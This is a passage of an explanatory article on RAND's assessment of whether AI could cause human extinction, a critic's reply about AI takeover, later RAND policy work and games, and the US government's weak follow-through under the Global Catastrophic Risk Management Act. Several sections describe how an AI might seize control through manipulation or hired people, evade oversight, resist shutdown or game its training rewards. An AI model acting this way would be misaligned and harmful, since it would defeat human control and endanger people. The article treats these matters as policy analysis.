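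Most of Vermeer's recommendations would be worth following even without a risk of extinction. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and more research on AI safety, which would also reduce smaller but more certain harms. Despite the finding that nuclear weapons can't cause extinction, cutting arsenals makes sense if an attacker could use them together with something else.

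He rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution. He argues that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and shouldn't give them up to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe. This is a poor argument against a temporary pause, which would only delay those benefits. He also doesn't say how large the risk would have to be to justify a shutdown.

### Extinction after a takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, replied the next month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It mainly objects that an AI could take control without killing everyone, or even very many people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argues that an AI might not even need violence if it could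 manipulate what people believe or steal money to hire them. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

If that's right, the argument based on the number of survivors is much weaker. The 800,000 survivors matter because they could hide, recover and have children, but an AI that controlled the planet could search for them for centuries or prevent them from rebuilding. Most of the other obstacles would shrink too. An AI that controlled the inspectors wouldn't have to hide a chemical industry from them, and it could make people maintain its machines until it had robots to do so. It might even cause extinction unintentionally, as people have done to many species just by using the land those species lived on.

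The Dutch example doesn't show that an AI could take over, though. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded it, and an AI would first have to get something equivalent. The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries kept fighting and freed the Dutch. The Observatory's argument requires control that is worldwide and permanent, but the Observatory offers little evidence for either. One commenter on the post asked for a concrete example of how an AI might take over, and defended RAND's decision to study only methods of killing everyone.

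The Observatory also complains that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would stick to three methods that humans have thought of. This is fair but hard to fix, because no study can evaluate a method that nobody has imagined. The Observatory likes the full report's focus on what AI can do rather than what AI wants, and it notes that the report treats both deception of leaders and unauthorized access to nuclear systems as serious risks. It is harder on Vermeer's article. It calls his conclusion that killing everyone would be very hard "vastly overconfident", but leaves out his next words, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility".

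The two sides could agree about the ash, the diseases and the gases and still disagree about extinction, because they make different assumptions about whether humanity would still be free to resist when the killing began. Vermeer's team assumed that people would isolate themselves and governments would watch for suspicious factories, while the Observatory assumes that the AI has already won by then.

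RAND's method can't test this premise, because it starts with a way of killing people and works out who would survive. A test would have to start earlier, with how an AI might gain power, whether people would notice in time, and whether they could take the power back. Experiments on whether AI models deceive their overseers would help with part of that, as would exercises in which officials face an AI that is slowly gaining influence, but neither would settle the question. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it.

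Some prominent researchers think an AI takeover may be close. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who worked on the robot-hand experiment that the 2024 assessment describes, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in a 2023 blog post, *My views on "doom"*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

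Christiano's statement is much more alarming than anything in the 2025 report, but doesn't contradict the report. He was talking about takeover, which might leave nearly everyone alive. The requirements are different too. Axios lists what AI would have to get better at before humans could lose control of it: planning far ahead, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Vermeer's list has two requirements that this one lacks, the aim of killing everyone and the ability to manage without people, and they may be the hardest to meet. Someone could consistently believe that takeover is likely by 2029 and that extinction by then is very unlikely. Christiano's statement does conflict with the 2024 assessment, which found no compelling evidence that AI could take control within 30 years.

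Surveys don't help much here, because they often combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher could give a high probability whether they expected everyone to die or expected people to live on under the control of machines.

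### RAND's later work

RAND's later studies have been more about what to do than about whether extinction is possible. In January and February 2025, Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 experts to judge 11 kinds of law and policy over three rounds. The study covered catastrophes including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, so it wasn't specifically about extinction.

The experts were not very hopeful about most of the options, and by the end they were more skeptical that most were feasible. They saw the most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards, and the least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating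 on steps that don't depend on such measures, such as well-designed disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for dangers.

The experts were judging whether measures were desirable and feasible, so a low rating for mandatory audits may mean that they didn't expect Congress to require audits, rather than that audits wouldn't work. The result is still awkward for Vermeer, who would rather rely on responsible development than stop AI, because these experts doubted that anyone would force developers to be responsible.

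Other work at RAND deals with people who might misuse AI. Axios mentions an April RAND report, without giving its title, that sets out nine strategies to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, including more controls and safeguards. These would address Alstott's fear directly. They would also make the pathogen scenario harder for an AI that needed human help, but would do little to stop an AI that was already in control.

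RAND's September 2026 paper on superintelligence comes closer to the Observatory's concerns. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes it in detail in *Import AI 473* (2026). The paper calls for the United States to keep its options open because so much about the next stage of AI is unknown, including how near the danger is, whether humans and advanced AI can coexist, and whether countries could agree to hold back. One aim of its strategy is to "ensure humanity's survival with agency", so survival alone would not be enough. That is close to what Boudreaux said on the panel. He and Geist gave different answers there, but they have since written a paper with Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026). That paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, also makes human agency a goal. Loss of control figures in RAND's exercises too, including the 26 games that Sytsma (2026)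 reviews in *Infinite Potential*.

The superintelligence paper covers seven broad strategies, some of them drastic. One is a verifiable worldwide halt to AI development above a certain level, which is close to the shutdown Vermeer had rejected the year before. The paper doesn't endorse this outright, but it says the case for buying time is stronger if danger is close. In another strategy, the United States halts its own most advanced work and, if necessary, destroys foreign programs.

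If everything else failed, the country would build scattered, self-sufficient settlements, hardened against attacks that use AI. In the 2025 report, isolated communities are the main reason a pandemic might not kill everyone, and this plan would prepare such communities in advance. They might well outlast a pandemic, but their chances would be much worse against the Observatory's AI, because they would not be hidden from it and it would have plenty of time.

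## What has the US government done with RAND's work?

The Act makes the assessment the first step in a process that should end with a tested plan for looking after civilians in a catastrophe. RAND finished its part in 2024. There is no readily available public record that the government has completed any of the later steps.

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the assessment with senior officials from across the government. The Secretary reports the results to four committees of Congress and must then add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. FEMA describes these as the plans for how federal agencies work together to prevent disasters, respond to them and recover. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting people's basic needs, such as food, water and shelter. FEMA tests the strategy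 in an exercise, and the Department of Homeland Security tells Congress how it went.

| Duty | Deadline in the law | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Report the assessment to Congress | December 23, 2023, then every ten years | RAND's assessment came out in October 2024; the date of any report to Congress is unclear |
| Add the strategy to federal emergency plans | None | None found |
| Test the strategy in an exercise | One year after the annex | None found |
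| Recommend ways to prepare, and any new powers needed | None | None found |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise | None found |

The assessment was about ten months late. RAND's researchers searched the main databases only 15 weeks before DHS's report was due, so they had little chance of meeting the deadline. The lack of a deadline for the annex matters more. Under the U.S. Code, the deadline for the exercise is counted from the annex, and the deadline for the final report from the exercise, so neither can be late until DHS writes the annex.

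DHS can also wait until December 2033 to update the assessment, which is far too long for a subject like AI. In *Global Existential Risks* (2024), political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. recommends an update every year or two. He was mostly interested in climate change, and read the assessment as showing that it is a serious problem but not an existential risk. He also praised the assessment for coming from an independent research center, out of the reach of political appointees. The research was independent, but the Secretary, who is a political appointee, decides what happens next.

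### What Congress took out of the bill

Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the original bill, S. 4488, in June 2022. *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, gives the abuse of AI as an example of an emerging risk. For this, it cites a report by the Global Challenges Foundation, not RAND's work. The committee published its version of the bill on December 13, and a weaker version became law ten days later as part of the annual defense bill.

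Both Senate versions, which appear together in the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have put the President in charge and given him 90 days to set up a committee of senior officials, with his representative as one of its two chairs. The law has no such committee and gives the job to DHS, whose only new authority is to coordinate the assessments and reports. A committee run partly from the White House would probably have had a better chance of getting other departments to cooperate.

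Congress also dropped the Director of National Intelligence and the National Intelligence Council from the list of officials to consult, and removed a review of how well the government could detect these threats early. The loss matters for AI because much of the relevant evidence is inside companies and foreign governments.

The Senate committee wanted the assessment to be unclassified and the strategy to be public, apart from any restricted annex. The law requires neither, so DHS could complete several of its duties without outsiders knowing. The bill that Portman and Peters introduced allowed one year for the strategy, but the committee removed that deadline when it turned the strategy into an annex.

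The most important cut was a second report, due 180 days after the assessment, on whether the government's plans for keeping itself running would survive the catastrophes assessed. In an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2022), supporters of the bill called those plans the country's "last line of defense" and said both the assessment and the review of the plans were critical. The review was the only later step that had to be based on the assessment. The law requires DHS to write a strategy for catastrophic incidents, but doesn't require it to use RAND's findings.

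### What DHS and FEMA have done

DHS's science directorate and FEMA asked HSOAC for the assessment, according to RAND (2024). But federal documents that cite it as a reason for acting are hard to find, and there is no clear case of it changing a federal policy.

A FEMA list from early 2025 includes annexes for biological, nuclear and chemical incidents, power outages, and threats to food and agriculture, as well as plans for evacuations and space weather. None is about AI, and none is described as the annex the Act requires. But the list may be incomplete, and FEMA keeps some of its plans off public websites for security reasons.

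FEMA runs a large national exercise every two years. The 2024 exercise was about a hurricane in Hawaii. The current one began in April 2026 and ends in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). In its scenario, a terrorist organization enables cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure. The participants include Colorado and the trade association for electric utilities. This would be useful practice for an attack that used AI, but the research service doesn't connect the exercise with the Act, and FEMA doesn't publish the results of these exercises.

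### Planning for a disaster caused by AI

RAND's assessment gave planners little to start from, since its entry for AI under response and recovery was "not applicable". However, the strategy doesn't have to be specific to AI, because the Act requires DHS to plan for any catastrophic incident. DHS must assume that critical infrastructure has failed, possibly including power, communications, transportation, health care and water. It must also assume that state and local governments can barely function, and that the military is fighting or can't help much for some other reason.

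Planners can prepare for these conditions without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is or exactly how it would happen. People need clean water during a long blackout, whether a storm or an AI caused it. A good annex would therefore cover much of the damage that the 2024 assessment describes.

It would be less useful against an AI that was still causing harm, because someone would have to stop the AI as well as help its victims. Unlike a hurricane, a hostile AI might adapt to the relief effort, for example by attacking the power grid again as soon as engineers repaired it. The Act also requires the strategy to cover alerts to the public, and an AI might send convincing false ones.

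RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) addresses that problem. It covers how to detect such incidents, alert the right people and contain the AI, which fills part of the gap in the 2024 assessment. A complete federal plan would need to cover these measures as well as food, water and medical care. The Act doesn't require DHS to use the report.

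FEMA also faces a legal complication, because it does much of its work under the Stafford Act, after the President declares an emergency or a major disaster. These declarations usually cover natural disasters, plus fires, floods and explosions from any cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). An AI that shut down hospitals or payment systems might cause none of these. The President could still send FEMA to coordinate, and FEMA deployed to 11 incidents outside the Stafford Act in 2022 and 2023. But it would be better to settle who leads and who pays before a disaster happens.

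### FEMA's uncertain future

FEMA would have to test the strategy and carry out much of it, but the agency's future is unsettled. President Trump suggested dissolving it in its current form, and in January 2025 he created a council to review it. The council approved its final report on May 7, 2026. According to FEMA (2026), the recommendations focus on letting states, local governments, tribes and territories take control of their own disaster management.

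Congress has been working on a different plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026) describes a bill that would make FEMA an independent agency outside DHS and move several duties from the Secretary to the head of FEMA. A House committee approved the bill 57 to 3 in September 2025. If the duties under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act stayed where they are, DHS would have to write the strategy and a separate agency would have to test it. That could work, but it would be one more reason for delay.

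The two plans differ, but the Congressional Research Service noted in September 2026 that both would have states do more. Giving states a larger role makes sense for ordinary disasters, which they already handle first, but it fits badly with the Act, which requires DHS to plan for a catastrophe that has left state governments largely unable to act. States also can't count on help from their neighbors if they are all in that position.

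The council seems to recognize this. According to *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026), a summary by the consulting firm KPMG, FEMA would concentrate on standards, coordination and support in catastrophes. Spending less time on small disasters might help FEMA prepare better for huge ones if it keeps enough experienced people, but the signs aren't good. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) added FEMA's disaster workforce to its list of high-risk problems in February 2025, and many staff have since left through voluntary departure programs. In 2026, a 76-day gap in funding also interrupted in-person training for emergency managers. Under these conditions, FEMA is likely to put off a strategy that has no deadline.

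### RAND's games for decisionmakers

RAND also tries to reach officials directly, through a series of games called "Infinite Potential". Players face a crisis involving advanced AI and decide what the government should do. Rich Girven, one of the researchers who run the games, compares them to the feedback that keeps a machine under control. He says policymakers need ways to learn as quickly as the technology changes.

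In the version of the game closest to fears about losing control of AI, rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President on security, and recommend a response. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of this game. Michael Vermeer, who led the extinction study, co-wrote the report.

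Another game begins with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. RAND ran it ten times with a total of 119 people, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026).

The 26 games in the November 2026 report were mostly about the economy. RAND held them between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers much faster than the safety net could handle. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

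The players were reacting to a scenario that RAND wrote, so their judgments are weak evidence about what AGI will do. They are better evidence about where officials would be unprepared, because players find out which powers and plans they lack when they try to use them. But playing a member of the Principals Committee is very different from serving on it, and RAND's summary of the 26 games doesn't give the number of players or how many were officials with the power to change anything.

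Still, the games could influence FEMA's national exercises, which are guided by priorities that the real Principals Committee often sets. If some of the committee's members or their advisers had played the rogue AI game, they might choose a similar scenario for a future exercise. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

### The dispute over donors and Biden's AI order

The best-known case of RAND influencing federal AI policy was separate from the Act. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that October. The order required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests.

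Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had long been concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. Critics worried that wealthy donors were using a respected institution to put their own priorities into government policy, at the expense of problems AI was already causing, such as discrimination. RAND acknowledged the funding and its help with the order, and defended that help as part of its usual work informing policymakers.

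RAND has a reasonable case. Governments are supposed to ask experts for advice, and Biden's officials were free to reject RAND's. The donors don't seem to have imposed a single view, since RAND's researchers disagree publicly about extinction and the 2025 report that donors helped pay for was not alarmist.

But donors can influence an institution without dictating its conclusions, by choosing which questions to fund. A government short of its own experts will tend to hear most about the questions that someone has paid to study. This concern hasn't gone away. RAND publishes a list of the Global and Emerging Risks division's current donors, which includes Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on existential risk from AI for years. Publishing the names helps, but the list doesn't show how much each donor gave or for which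 studies.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He didn't need Congress to do so because it was an executive order. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is a law that only Congress can repeal, so DHS must still give Congress a strategy.
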